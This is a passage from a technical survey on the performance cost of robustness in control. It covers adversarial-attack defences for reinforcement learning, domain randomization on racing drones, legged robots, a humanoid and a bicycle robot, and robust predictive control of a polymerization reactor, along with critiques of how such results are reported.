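The three defences look about equally good under SA-RL. But ATLA loses 96% of its return under PA-AD, while the other two keep more than half, so a test with only SA-RL would have missed ATLA's main weakness. Nakanishi and colleagues' ATLA agent kept a return of 2,408 on the same robot with the same error limit, but the agent and the attacks were different, and either could explain the gap.

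By contrast, a weak attack on the ordinary policy understates the gain from protection, so the estimated break-even probability is too high.

### Which run gets reported

The same method can produce very different policies from different seeds. Liu and colleagues list the median and the best of 21 training runs for two defences, measured under PA-AD:

| Robot | PA-ATLA, median | PA-ATLA, best | WocaR, median | WocaR, best |
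|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,521 | 3,129 | 2,579 | 3,284 |
| Walker | 2,248 | 3,561 | 2,722 | 4,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,840 | 4,260 | 4,269 | 4,579 |
| Ant | 2,986 | 3,529 | 3,164 | 4,273 |

The best run scored between 7% and 58% higher than the median. WocaR had the higher median on all four robots, but PA-ATLA's best run beat WocaR's median on three of them. Liu and colleagues also list figures for their own method, but its medians on Walker and Ant are probably copying errors, because they are identical to WocaR's best runs and contradict the paper's main results.

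Comparing a robust method's best run with an ordinary method's typical run can also hide a loss of nominal return. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of 21 runs is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best few runs has a similar effect. Patterson and colleagues came closest to SAC's published results, including their small spread, when they kept only the best 5 of 30 runs. They did this only to reproduce the original figures, and they call it bad practice.

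An owner who plans to train 21 policies and deploy the best one could reasonably judge a method by its best run. But the ordinary method should then also get 21 runs, and the attacks used to select the policy should differ from those used to measure its reported return.

Selecting a run by its attacked return and then quoting its nominal return tends to inflate the price. Suppose five runs of a robust method have these returns, and the ordinary method has an average nominal return of 3,400:

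| Run | Nominal return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 900 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 1,700 |

The average loss in nominal return over all five runs is 160. The loss is 500 if the researcher picks the run with the best attacked return, and −100, an apparent gain, if the researcher picks the run with the best nominal return. Picking one run biases the estimate because, in this example, the runs that resist attacks best have the lowest nominal returns. Real runs may not follow that pattern.

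Choosing which version of a policy to keep from a single training run can have the same effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained a policy that steers four robots across a small grid without collisions. Selecting by success without attacks usually gave an early, somewhat fragile version, while selecting by success under attack gave a later one that resisted attacks much better but earned slightly less reward without them. If researchers select the robust policy by its score under attack and the ordinary policy by its score without attacks, some of the measured loss comes from the selection rule. The loss was small here, since the selected policy succeeded 96.7% of the time without attacks, compared with 95.8% for the unprotected one.

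Liang and colleagues train ten agents per method and report the one with the median return under attack. This avoids most of the bias, but the nominal return still comes from a single agent. The problem is worse for ordinary policies because attacks often destroy nearly all of their return, so ranking them by what is left is close to picking one at random.

Li and colleagues and Nakanishi and colleagues both reported results for median agents. Their unprotected PPO agents scored 5,048 and 5,917 respectively on HalfCheetah, a difference of 17%. Different training settings may explain part of this difference, but it is much larger than the 4% to 6% that most defences lost on HalfCheetah in Li and colleagues' tests.

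### Equal training steps

Robust methods often learn more slowly, so comparing all methods after the same number of training steps can exaggerate the performance loss from robustness. On Walker, M2TD3 started more slowly than plain TD3 but had the highest return of the methods plotted after five million steps. A comparison that stopped earlier would probably have shown a loss that disappeared with more training. Patterson and colleagues point out that shortening experiments on Atari games, another common benchmark, dramatically changes the ranking of learning algorithms.

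When the training budget is fixed, slow learning lowers the performance the owner gets, so it is reasonable to report this loss. Reporting it is misleading if readers take the loss to be permanent. A plot of return against training steps shows whether the robust method was still improving when training ended.

Extra training can hide a performance loss. Liu and colleagues' method trains five policies in sequence, each starting from the one before. On Ant, the first policy trains for 5 million steps and the other four for 2.5 million each, 15 million in total. The whole process takes about twice as long as training the older defences. The method had higher nominal returns than those defences on all four robots, but some of this advantage may come from the longer training.

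### Scores that can't be subtracted

On Zouitine and colleagues' scale from 0 for plain TD3 to 1 for M2TD3, the score of a return v is

(v − v of TD3) / |v of M2TD3 − v of TD3|

Zouitine and colleagues apply the formula separately to worst-case and average returns, so one unit is a different number of points in each. On Hopper, the worst-case return is 69 for TD3 and 274 for M2TD3, so one unit is 204 points. Their average returns are 733 and 1,193, so one unit is 460 points.

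On Hopper, RARL scored 0.50 for the worst case and −0.99 for the average. By these scores, it lost about twice as much as it gained, but in points it gained 101 and lost 457, about 4.5 times as much.

Subtracting the scores can make a net loss look like a net gain. Suppose a method scores 0.6 for the worst case and −0.4 for the average. The scores add up to a gain of 0.2, but the method gained 123 points in the worst case and lost 184 on average. Even in points, adding the two is only meaningful if the worst case and an average robot are equally common. The break-even formula avoids that assumption by using the actual frequency of the worst case.

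The size of a scoring unit also differs between robots. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 beat TD3's worst-case return by only 11%, so small differences turn into large scores. Action-robust training scored −2.22 because its worst-case return was 25% lower than TD3's. On Hopper, M2TD3's worst-case return was almost four times TD3's, so action-robust training scored only −0.31 even though its return was 92% lower than TD3's. Averaging these scores across robots gives the most weight to the robots where TD3 and M2TD3 differ least.

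The gap used as the unit can be mostly noise. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 beats TD3 in the worst case by 7,324 points, but the standard error of that gap is about 9,300. M2TD3 could easily finish below TD3 in a repeat of the experiment, which would change its normalized score from 1 to −1.

Raw returns also let readers catch mistakes. The suite lists an average score of 0.44 for action-robust training on Ant, but the score calculated from the raw returns is 0.54.

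### Noise

M2TD3's average return on Walker was 4,311 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 878, or about 20%. If two methods both vary this much, their average returns must differ by about 29% for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level with five runs each, or by about 19% with ten. A 5% loss would need about 125 runs per method to reach that level. Many of the losses reported for defences against false readings are below 7%, so most of these studies used far too few runs to distinguish them from zero.

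Patterson and colleagues consider averages over three or five runs risky in most cases, because a few lucky runs can make a method look more consistent than it is. They recommend giving the two methods being compared the same random starting conditions and reporting a confidence interval for the difference. The effect of a hard starting position then partly cancels out, so fewer runs are enough.

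Simulators also allow an exact comparison for a single trained agent. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent in a deterministic simulator behaves identically on every run with the same seed. Researchers can therefore run it with and without a disturbance and attribute the whole difference to the disturbance. This removes the noise between episodes, but not the differences between training runs.

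The measured worst-case return is also biased downward, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Testing more settings increases this bias and makes the policy look worse. Suppose a policy's true return is 1,000 under every setting and each measurement has a standard error of 100. The lowest measured return then averages 846 with 10 settings, 749 with 100 and 676 with 1,000.

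This bias is smaller for policies whose returns vary less between episodes. With a standard error of 20, the lowest of 1,000 measurements would average 935. A robust policy that only reduced this variation could therefore appear to raise the worst case by 259 points.

Patterson and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which picking the best of many training settings overstates a method's return. Researchers usually correct this by retesting the selected setting with new seeds. The same correction works for the worst case, where they find the setting with the lowest return and measure it again over new episodes. The second measurement is unbiased for that setting, although a different setting may actually be the worst.

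This bias is too small to explain ATLA's fall to 220 on Ant. Liu and colleagues reported ATLA's return against the strongest of 108 trained adversaries over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 338. Even if all 108 were equally strong, picking the lowest result would lower the return by only about 120 points, while ATLA lost more than 5,000.

### What to report

A study that measures the price of robustness should:

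- Give the nominal, average and worst-case returns of both the ordinary and the robust policy in raw units. Scaled scores can be added, but not used as a substitute.
- Tune the ordinary learner on the same task, with as many settings and training steps as the robust one, and show that both have stopped improving.
- Report every training run, including failed ones. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest ten as a default, but small losses need many more. If the study selects a single run or version, it should use the same rule for both methods.
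- Test several strengths of disturbance, starting from zero. In a hypothetical example from Fujimoto and colleagues, three agents have the same average return as conditions get worse, but the one that starts highest ends up lowest.
- Use several kinds of attack, including adversaries trained against the finished policy, and measure the worst case again over new episodes.
- Explain the choice of range, for example with the payloads a robot actually carries or the measured error of its sensors.

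## How much speed and skill do robots give up to work outside the simulator?

On two real racing drones, policies trained without domain randomization failed after a few gates. Policies trained with 10% randomization flew fastest, and raising it to 30% cut mean speed by 10% on one drone and 19% on the other. A walking humanoid needed wider randomization ranges than the drones did, while a four-legged walking robot needed no randomization. The difference probably depends on how well the simulator matched the hardware.

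No real robot matches its nominal model exactly, so a policy with no protection against model error may be the worst one available on hardware, however high its return on the nominal model. The loss on the real robot is therefore the one that matters here.

Learning by trial and error takes a very large number of attempts. Researchers therefore commonly train policies in simulation and then run them on real robots, as *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) traces the randomization of physical parameters back to a robot arm that pushed objects. Researchers later used this method for a robot hand that handled a Rubik's cube. On robots that fly, walk or ride, any loss of performance tends to appear as lower speed, which is easy to measure.

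### Why a policy for many bodies moves more slowly

A drone flying around a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so its top speed in the bend grows with the square root of the acceleration its motors can provide. If the motors may be up to 10% weaker than the nominal model assumes, a policy that must hold the bend on every drone in that range can fly at no more than √0.9, or 95%, of the nominal top speed. The limit falls to 89% if the motors may be up to 20% weaker, and to 84% if they may be up to 30% weaker. Stronger drones could take the bend faster, but a policy that can't measure motor strength flies them all at the speed the weakest can manage.

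The policy is trained to maximize its average reward across drones. Flying every drone a little slower often earns a higher average than flying fast and crashing the weakest ones halfway round, because a crash usually ends the training episode and forfeits all the reward still to come.

### Racing drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Ferede, Blaha and colleagues measured this trade-off on two racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. The 5-inch drone has about twice as much thrust for its weight. The track is a figure of eight with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. At every step, the policy's reward is how much closer the drone has moved to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating fast. A crash subtracts 10 points. In simulation, a crash or a missed gate ends the flight, which otherwise lasts 12 seconds.

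They estimated each drone's parameters from manually piloted flights and used these values as the nominal model. During training, they multiplied every parameter by a random factor, for example between 0.9 and 1.1 in the 10% setting. They also trained one general policy to fly both drones, using a much wider range. They then tested each policy in 1,000 simulated flights and, on the drone it was meant for, in three real ones. The real figures below are averages over those three flights:

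| Drone and randomization | Simulated reward | Simulated crashes | Real reward | Real mean speed, m/s | Real gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch, none | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 3-inch, 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| 3-inch, 20% | 69.0 | 0% | 55.6 | 6.5 | 35.3 |
| 3-inch, 30% | 60.0 | 0% | 53.6 | 6.4 | 37.0 |
| 3-inch, general policy | 64.7 | 5.4% | 49.3 | 6.4 | 31.0 |
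| 5-inch, none | 99.4 | 2.0% | 13.0 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| 5-inch, 10% | 92.8 | 1.5% | 72.2 | 8.7 | 46.3 |
| 5-inch, 20% | 88.3 | 0.3% | 71.3 | 8.1 | 48.3 |
| 5-inch, 30% | 74.0 | 0.1% | 62.9 | 7.0 | 41.7 |
| 5-inch, general policy | 76.8 | 1.2% | 61.1 | 7.8 | 46.0 |

Choosing by simulated reward alone would lead an engineer to the wrong policy. For both drones, the policy without randomization earned the most reward in simulation but passed only 5 to 13 gates in each real flight. On the 3-inch drone, 10% randomization lowered the simulated reward by 1% and raised the real reward from about 8 to 60. Increasing randomization from 10% to 30% lowered the real reward by 10% on the 3-inch drone and by 13% on the 5-inch drone.

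In real flight, the 3-inch policy trained without randomization averaged 6.5 m/s, slightly faster than the policy trained with 30% randomization, but it missed the gates, a failure that mean speed alone would not show.

By the break-even formula, with L as the drop in simulated reward and G as the rise in real reward, 10% randomization is better than none even when a large mismatch between simulator and hardware is unlikely. On the 3-inch drone, it has the higher average reward if the chance of a mismatch as large as this drone's is above about 2%. On the 5-inch drone, where 10% randomization lowered the simulated reward by 7%, the threshold is about 10%. For 30% randomization on the 3-inch drone, the threshold is 29%. Both real drones did differ that much from their models, so even the policies trained with 30% randomization did far better on them than those trained with none.

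Ferede and colleagues also replayed every real flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. With 10% randomization, the 3-inch drone's reward was 23% lower in real flight than in the replay. The gap was 20% with 20% randomization and 12% with 30%. As randomization increased, the drone performed worse in real flight, but its performance was easier to predict from the simulator.

The replays roughly test the calculation about the bend. On the 3-inch drone, simulated mean speed was 96% of that of the policy without randomization at the 10% setting, 86% at 20% and 78% at 30%. On the 5-inch drone, it was 93%, 88% and 71%. The square-root rule predicts 95%, 89% and 84%, which is close for the two narrower ranges but too high for the widest. The match may be partly luck, because the rule accounts only for thrust, while training also varied drag, motor response and the turning effect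 of each propeller.

Each successful policy flew three times with almost the same result, even though the battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty by the third. With 10% randomization, the 3-inch drone's reward stayed between 59.3 and 60.0. The difference between 10% and 30% is therefore much larger than the variation between flights. But Ferede and colleagues appear to have trained only one network per setting, and training with another random seed could easily reverse a small difference, such as 72.2 against 71.3 on the 5-inch drone. On that drone, the 20% policy also passed two more gates per flight than the 10% policy, so the best range depends on whether performance is measured by reward or by gates passed.

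The reward probably slowed the drone more than moderate randomization did. Ferede and colleagues calculated that the 5-inch drone's fastest possible lap, ignoring drag, was 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if it had to pass through the centres of the gates. Their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. Because the policies were rewarded for approaching the centres, training did little to encourage them to cut close to the edges. Rewarding shorter lap times might recover more speed than choosing a better randomization range.

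### One policy for two drones

The general policy could fly both drones, but in real flights it earned 17% less reward on the 3-inch drone and 15% less on the 5-inch one than the policy specialised for each drone with 10% randomization. The specialised policies crashed in virtually every simulated flight with the other drone, even when trained with 30% randomization, because the two drones' parameter ranges do not overlap.

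The general policy trained on far more varied drones than the 30% policies, yet it earned more reward in simulation on both models, so the width of a range doesn't determine the loss by itself. One likely reason is that every parameter changed separately in the 30% setting, so one propeller could turn the drone much more strongly than the other three. The general policy's training drones differed greatly from each other, but the four propellers on any one drone were fairly alike. A drone with unequal propellers tends to tilt by itself, and a policy that must always be ready to correct this probably flies more slowly.

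The same restriction may have hurt the general policy on the 3-inch drone. In the identified model, how strongly each propeller rolls the drone ranges from 479 to 650, a spread of 171. The general policy trained with a spread of at most 100, so this drone lies slightly outside its training range. That could explain the policy's 5.4% crash rate in simulation, and why its real reward was 29% below the replay on the 3-inch drone but only 21% below it on the 5-inch one.

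Giving the general policy information about the drone's parameters did not clearly raise its reward in simulation. Ferede and colleagues gave the network the true parameters, with and without added noise, and in other versions its recent actions or states, from which it could have inferred them. They suggest that longer training, different settings or another way of representing the parameters might change the result. Part of the lost speed may therefore come from the difficulty of learning to fly many drones at once, not only from missing information.

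### A four-legged robot protected against a delay it did not have

Xie and colleagues trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot (diagonal legs swing together) and pace (the two legs on one side swing together). Unlike the drones, which needed some randomization, Laikago worked outside the simulator without any. When the researchers added randomization, the top trotting speed fell 18%, from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot. They do not report how many runs these speeds come from.

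In this case, protection reduced performance without a clear benefit. If the unprotected robot already works, G is zero, and the break-even formula gives a probability of 100%. The randomized training varied body mass by 20% and the delay between sensing and acting from 0 to 20 milliseconds, although the manufacturer's mass figure is typically within 5% of the true value and the delay is usually below 4 milliseconds.

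Xie and colleagues studied the side effects on policies with two design choices closer to those of an earlier team, which had needed extra adaptation on the same robot model. One version had no measurement of body velocity, and the other used stiff motor control. They increased each disturbance in simulation until the robot could no longer stay up for 10 seconds, and averaged the limits over three trained policies per setting:

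| Policy | Extra load, kg | Delay, ms | Sideways push, N | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity measurement | 18 | 12 | 22 | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | Worked |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 | 17 | 18 | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | Failed |

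Randomization made these policies tolerate delays of around 40 milliseconds, about ten times the robot's actual delay. They became less tolerant of pushes, although for the stiff trot the difference is within the variation between training runs. With randomization, the pacing robot could also carry only half as much extra load, even though training had varied its mass. This is possibly because a policy trained to handle delayed information has to react less sharply, which makes it less able to handle other disturbances.

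Randomization did not fix either design's problems on hardware, but changing the designs did. Without a velocity measurement, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. With stiff motors, the trotting robot moved rigidly and sometimes kicked backwards when a foot had not yet touched the ground.

Both in simulation and on the robot, a policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, tolerated delays of 32 milliseconds, compared with 17 milliseconds for the policy trained without randomization. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause trouble. To protect the hardware, they ran the full set of robustness tests on the real robot with only one policy per gait.

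These results come from fairly slow gaits, and Xie and colleagues expected running and jumping to be harder to transfer. Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023) support this in *Barkour*, which tests four-legged robots on an obstacle course modelled on dog agility competitions. They found that a standard set of randomized parameters was enough below 1 m/s. For climbing and jumping, where their robot could exceed 2 m/s, its behaviour on hardware differed noticeably from simulation, so they also had to vary the torso's inertia, the motor model and the friction in the joints. Fast robots may therefore need the most randomization and also have the most speed to lose.

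### Too little and too much randomization on a humanoid

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested three widths of randomization for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The policy had to follow a commanded forward speed, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and the actual speed:

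| Range | Mass of each body part | Motor strength | Delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | Up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Medium | ±40% | ±20% | Up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | Up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The error was 72% higher with the narrow range than with the medium range, and 32% higher with the wide range. Cha and colleagues attribute the wide range's error to overly conservative behaviour. The range hardly affected sideways speed or turning.

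These tests probably used the simulator MuJoCo in place of the real robot, since the error for the medium range is identical to the one from the team's MuJoCo tests. The team had trained the policies in a different simulator, Isaac Gym. A policy trained with a narrow range can fail in MuJoCo because the two simulators compute motion differently, even when both describe the same robot. The real robot may differ from Isaac Gym in other ways, so the best range on hardware could be narrower or wider.

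The errors are more useful for comparing ranges than for judging how well the robot walks. In another simulated test with a command of 0.8 m/s, the policies trained with the medium range averaged 0.42 m/s, so their average error was at least 0.38 m/s. That is nearly twice the 0.201 in the table, so the two tests can't have used the same conditions.

The best setting was about 10% for the drones and 40% for the masses of the humanoid's body parts, while the four-legged robot did best with none. These percentages apply to different parameters and are hard to compare directly, but their order makes sense. Ferede and colleagues had fitted the drone's model to its own flights, and the four-legged robot had accurate mass data and soft motor control that tolerates model errors. The humanoid, TOCABI, has motors that drive its joints through 100:1 gears, whose friction and elasticity are difficult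 to simulate.

Policies trained with the medium randomization range walked the real TOCABI robot across an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then changed the robot's feet, added 3 kg to each foot, mounted extra batteries and had it walk onto a soft gym mat 6 cm thick at 0.4 m/s. The robot fell with the randomized policies from all three training seeds. Randomizing mass and friction over wide ranges did not protect it against a soft floor, which the training had never included.

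Their own method made the robot more robust without making it walk less accurately. At the start of each training episode, it draws random weights for a small neural network. The network adds torques of up to 50 newton-metres to the joints, depending on how the robot is moving. Only half of the simulated robots receive these torques, so the policy is also trained on the nominal robot. The policies from all three training seeds crossed the mat, and their accuracy on the laboratory floor was similar to that of ordinary randomization.

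In simulation, the new method also did better under nominal conditions. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, its policies averaged 0.83 m/s, compared with 0.42 m/s for ordinary randomization. When Cha and colleagues set joint damping and friction to the highest values in the randomization ranges, the averages fell to 0.72 and 0.17 m/s. Ordinary randomization left the robot slow even in conditions it had trained for. At least in that simulator, most of the speed loss was avoidable, because training with a different kind of disturbance made the robot both faster and more robust.

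### A bicycle robot that lost no speed

Randomization did not reduce speed in one test of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a robot that balances on two wheels and can jump. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with randomization and one without, both on artificial mountain-bike trails. They then tested the policies with all randomization switched off, running 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels. The policy trained with randomization averaged 2.73 m/s and the other 2.6 m/s.

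The speed gain came mostly from the easier trails. The randomized robot was 14% faster on the easiest trails, but the two speeds were practically equal on the hardest. The loss on the nominal robot was in reliability rather than speed. Over all five levels, the randomized robot failed about twice as often (11% against 6%), and on the hardest trails 78% of randomized robots survived, compared with 88% of the others.

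The higher speed may be a side effect of the randomization, which included starting the robot at anywhere from 0 to 2 m/s forwards. Jenelten and colleagues found this particularly useful, because robots that start out moving learn to ride forwards almost immediately. The policy trained without randomization lacked this advantage. Both policies also trained for only 3,000 rounds, compared with 16,000 for those in the main tests, so the slower one might have caught up with more training. Each result comes from a single seed.

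The unrandomized policies vibrated strongly and fell immediately on the real robot. Their better survival in simulation did not carry over to hardware, and neither did the high simulated rewards of the unrandomized drone policies.

More randomization would not have prevented most of the outdoor failures. Jenelten and colleagues analysed 67 failed runs on a trail in Zurich. The robot left the trail in 23 of them, slipped in 20, hit a narrow obstacle in 14 and received a faulty map of the ground in 10. Only slipping is mainly a matter of physics, and the robot still slipped even though its training had varied the ground's friction. Many of the other failures involved objects that the robot's sensors missed or misread. The team widened the randomization slightly before the last day of testing, but the distance the robot rode before falling did not differ significantly from the distance on the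 earlier days they analysed.

### One policy for many trails or obstacles

A policy can also lose speed because it has to work in many environments, even on the same robot. Jenelten and colleagues trained one policy on a digital copy of a single trail, where it averaged 5.57 m/s and completed all 1,000 simulated runs. The policy they used outdoors had trained on 46 km of varied artificial trails, and averaged 3.26 m/s on the real trail. They conclude that generalization reduces speed, here by a factor of about 1.7.

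The move to hardware probably explains only part of that gap between a simulated ride and a real one. Even in simulation, the general policy averaged only 3.3 m/s on artificial trails. On an indoor track, its average lap took 6.1 seconds in simulation and 6.85 seconds over 130 real laps, an 11% lower speed. The team had also tuned the training for speeds of 3 to 5 m/s, and the two policies rode different trails, so the true effect of specialisation could be well below 1.7-fold. The specialised policy seemed to have memorised the turns of its simulated trail. Jenelten and colleagues did not run it on the real trail and expected it to fail there.

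Caluwaerts and colleagues compared specialist policies with a generalist on the same real obstacle course. A program switched between the three specialists, which were for walking, climbing and jumping. The generalist was a single network that had learned to imitate all three. The course has poles to weave through, a steep ramp up and down, and a half-metre board to jump over, with a table at either end. A robot starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.1 for each obstacle it fails or skips, and 0.01 for every full second beyond about 11.

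The specialists averaged a score of 0.77 and a time of 24.6 seconds over 71 runs, while the generalist averaged 0.73 and 25.8 seconds over 19 runs. The generalist therefore scored about 5% lower and took about 5% longer, and with this many runs the difference is unlikely to be chance. Caluwaerts and colleagues explain it much as they explain the slowdown with many bodies. When the switching program picks a specialist, that choice already reflects which obstacle comes next, but the generalist has to work this out from the shape of the ground and its own movements. The generalist did move more smoothly between obstacles, and it could run a rearranged course without new rules for switching policies.

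Training one policy on all the terrains by trial and error instead of imitation caused a much larger loss. On the real robot, that policy walked down from the table and wove through the poles, but it failed the jump and could not climb the ramp, even though half of its training had been on slopes. The network trained by imitation managed all three skills, so one policy can clearly perform them all, and the trial-and-error policy fell short because of its training.

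## What does robust predictive control cost a process plant?

Robust predictive control reduces a process plant's output or increases its energy use. On a simulated polymerization reactor, a batch took about 10% longer with the most efficient robust controller than with an ordinary controller that had an exact model, and 66% longer with the crudest robust controller. On simulated gas networks, protecting against uncertain demand raised energy use by 1% to 3%. None of the studies ran its controllers on a physical plant.

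All the controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which replans at every step. Lucia and Engell's *Potential and Limitations of Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* calls MPC a standard technique in process control, mainly because it directly handles limits on temperatures, pressures and flows.

### Why profit pushes a plant against its limits

*Handling uncertainty in economic nonlinear model predictive control* (Lucia, Andersson and colleagues, 2014) simulates an industrial reactor using a model from the chemical company BASF. The reactor turns monomer into polymer, and the reaction gives off a lot of heat. The controller sets the monomer feed rate and the temperatures of two cooling flows to finish each batch as soon as possible.

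Two limits stand in the way. For the polymer to have the right properties, the reactor must stay within 2 °C of 90 °C. It must also be safe if the cooling fails. In that case the remaining monomer would react and heat the contents, and the temperature they reach must not exceed 109 °C. This safety temperature is

T + (H/c)·m

where T is the current reactor temperature, H the heat released per kilogram of monomer, c the heat capacity of the contents and m the share of the contents that is unreacted monomer. With the nominal values, H/c is 190 °C. At 90 °C the reactor can therefore hold up to 10% monomer, because 90 + 190 × 0.10 = 109. The reaction runs faster the more monomer there is, so a controller in a hurry keeps the monomer right at the limit.

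If the reaction releases 30% more heat than the model predicts, H/c is 247 °C, and 10% monomer would take the contents to almost 115 °C. To stay safe in this case too, the controller has to keep the monomer below 7.7%, which slows the reaction by about 23% while the safety limit is the binding constraint. Engineers call this retreat from a limit "back-off". The slower reaction is unavoidable if the heat really is 30% higher, but if the nominal value was right, the time is lost only because the controller is robust.

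Backing off by even one degree, from 109 to 108 °C, slows the reaction by about 5%. The one-state controller from the opening section had no such limit, so a small shift barely affected its performance.

Keeping a safety margin above the minimum purity also reduces profit. In a hypothetical example, a plant blends a pure stream with a cheaper one that is 80% pure, and the product must be at least 95% pure. The blend can contain up to 25% of the cheaper stream. If the real purity may be one point lower than the model predicts, the plant has to aim for 96%, and the cheaper stream's maximum share falls to 20%.

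Lucia and Engell show back-off in a second simulated reactor, with a temperature limit of 140 °C and one reaction parameter uncertain by ±10%. Ordinary MPC kept to the limits when its model was exact, but overshot the temperature limit by almost 20 °C when the parameter was lower than expected. A robust design stayed far enough below the limit in every case, without a manually chosen margin, but made significantly less product. The ordinary controller's higher output in the low-parameter case is not a fair benchmark, because the reactor exceeded its temperature limit.

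The same reactor was also tested on holding a set concentration, with no limit to respect. With an exact model, the robust design's tracking cost was 20% higher than the ordinary one's, but its total over the three parameter values was about 10% lower. Once both controllers corrected their targets using the measured error, they performed about equally well. The robust design had a clear advantage again only when Lucia and Engell added a temperature limit, which the ordinary controller broke.

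### Five ways to plan for an uncertain plant

The designs differ mainly in how much the controller can rely on its own later corrections. In an invented example, a controller must keep a temperature as close as possible to a limit while an unknown disturbance raises or lowers it by up to 1 °C at every step.

The simplest design is ordinary MPC with worst-case parameter values in its model. In the example, the controller would assume a disturbance of +1 °C at every step. This takes no extra computing, but the plant runs cooler than necessary whenever the disturbance is below +1 °C.

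**Open-loop min-max control** plans one sequence of actions that must respect the limits in every case. The errors in the example add up, so the temperature could be 3 °C too high after three steps, and the plan for the third step has to stay 3 °C below the limit. This margin is larger than necessary, because the controller will measure the temperature again before then and can correct it. Replanning removes some of the excess, since the controller carries out only the first action of each plan. But that action must still be one that a single fixed sequence can follow without breaking the limits in any case, and the controller can't take back monomer it has already fed to the reactor.

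**Feedback rules.** Here the plan includes corrections of a fixed form,

u = v + K·x

where v is a planned action, x the predicted state of the plant and K a gain that the controller chooses along with v. If the rule cancels half of any temperature error at each step, the error in the example can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 °C. The drawback is that one proportional rule has to serve every case.

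Multi-stage MPC plans with a tree of scenarios. If each of two uncertain parameters can be low, nominal or high, the tree has nine branches. The first action must be the same in all of them, because it is chosen before measurements can show which branch is real. Later actions can differ between branches, since new measurements will have arrived by then. The controller picks the plan with the best average result that keeps every branch within the limits. With three values for each parameter, every additional parameter triples the number of branches. For a nonlinear plant, the tree guarantees safety only for the values it contains, though Lucia and colleagues note that trees built from the extreme values work well in practice.

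A **tube-based controller** plans a single path with the nominal model, and a second controller steers the real plant back towards it. The errors stay inside a band around the path, called the tube, so the path must be far enough from every limit for the whole tube to fit. If the second controller cancels half of each error, the required distance in the example is again 2 °C. Planning one path is quick, but the second controller forces the plant back to that path even when a different one would suit the real parameters better.

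### Batch times on the BASF reactor

Lucia and colleagues let the heat of reaction and a constant that sets the reaction's speed differ from the model's values by up to 30% in either direction. They ran each controller on all nine combinations of low, nominal and high values. The controllers acted every 50 seconds and planned about 17 minutes ahead.

Standard MPC aimed for 90 °C, the middle of the allowed range, which already left some room for error. It still broke the limits in three of the nine cases, all with the higher heat of reaction. Correcting the target with the measured temperature error reduced the violations but did not prevent them. The other designs kept to the limits in all nine cases. Their batch times in hours were:

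| Design | Both parameters nominal | Both 30% high | Both 30% low | Average of nine cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MPC | 1.81 | Limits broken | 2.88 | Limits broken in three |
| Worst-case parameters | 3.00 | 2.15 | 5.11 | 3.35 |
| One input sequence | 2.42 | 2.22 | 3.39 | 2.63 |
| Feedback rule, constant | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.92 | 2.34 |
| Feedback rule, changing at each step | 2.01 | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.29 |
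| Multi-stage | 1.84 | 2.03 | 2.68 | 2.10 |

When the controller planned with worst-case parameters and the actual parameters had those values, a batch took 2.15 hours, only 6% longer than with multi-stage MPC. When both parameters were low, a batch took 5.11 hours, almost twice as long as with multi-stage MPC, because the controller kept feeding monomer cautiously even though the reactor was producing far less heat than the worst case assumed.

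Multi-stage MPC cut the batch time from 3.35 hours with worst-case parameters to 2.10 hours. Lucia and colleagues put this improvement at approximately 60%, which is relative to the shorter time. Relative to the longer time, it is a 37% reduction. Some of the reduction comes from a change of objective. The objective for the standard and worst-case controllers included holding the temperature near 90 °C as well as producing polymer. The other designs, including multi-stage MPC, were optimized only for fast production and could use the whole temperature range. With an exact model, this change alone shortened batches by about 7.5%.

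The change of objective also hides most of the increase in batch time caused by robustness. With nominal parameters, a batch took 1.84 hours under multi-stage MPC and 1.81 under standard MPC, but standard MPC with the faster objective would have needed only about 1.67. Compared with that, the batch time rises by 10% for multi-stage MPC, 20% for changing feedback rules, 27% for a constant rule and 45% for one input sequence. For worst-case parameters, the fair comparison is with the standard controller that has the same temperature target, and the rise is 66%. If the reactor ran batches back to back all day, it would finish about 13 under multi-stage MPC instead of 14.

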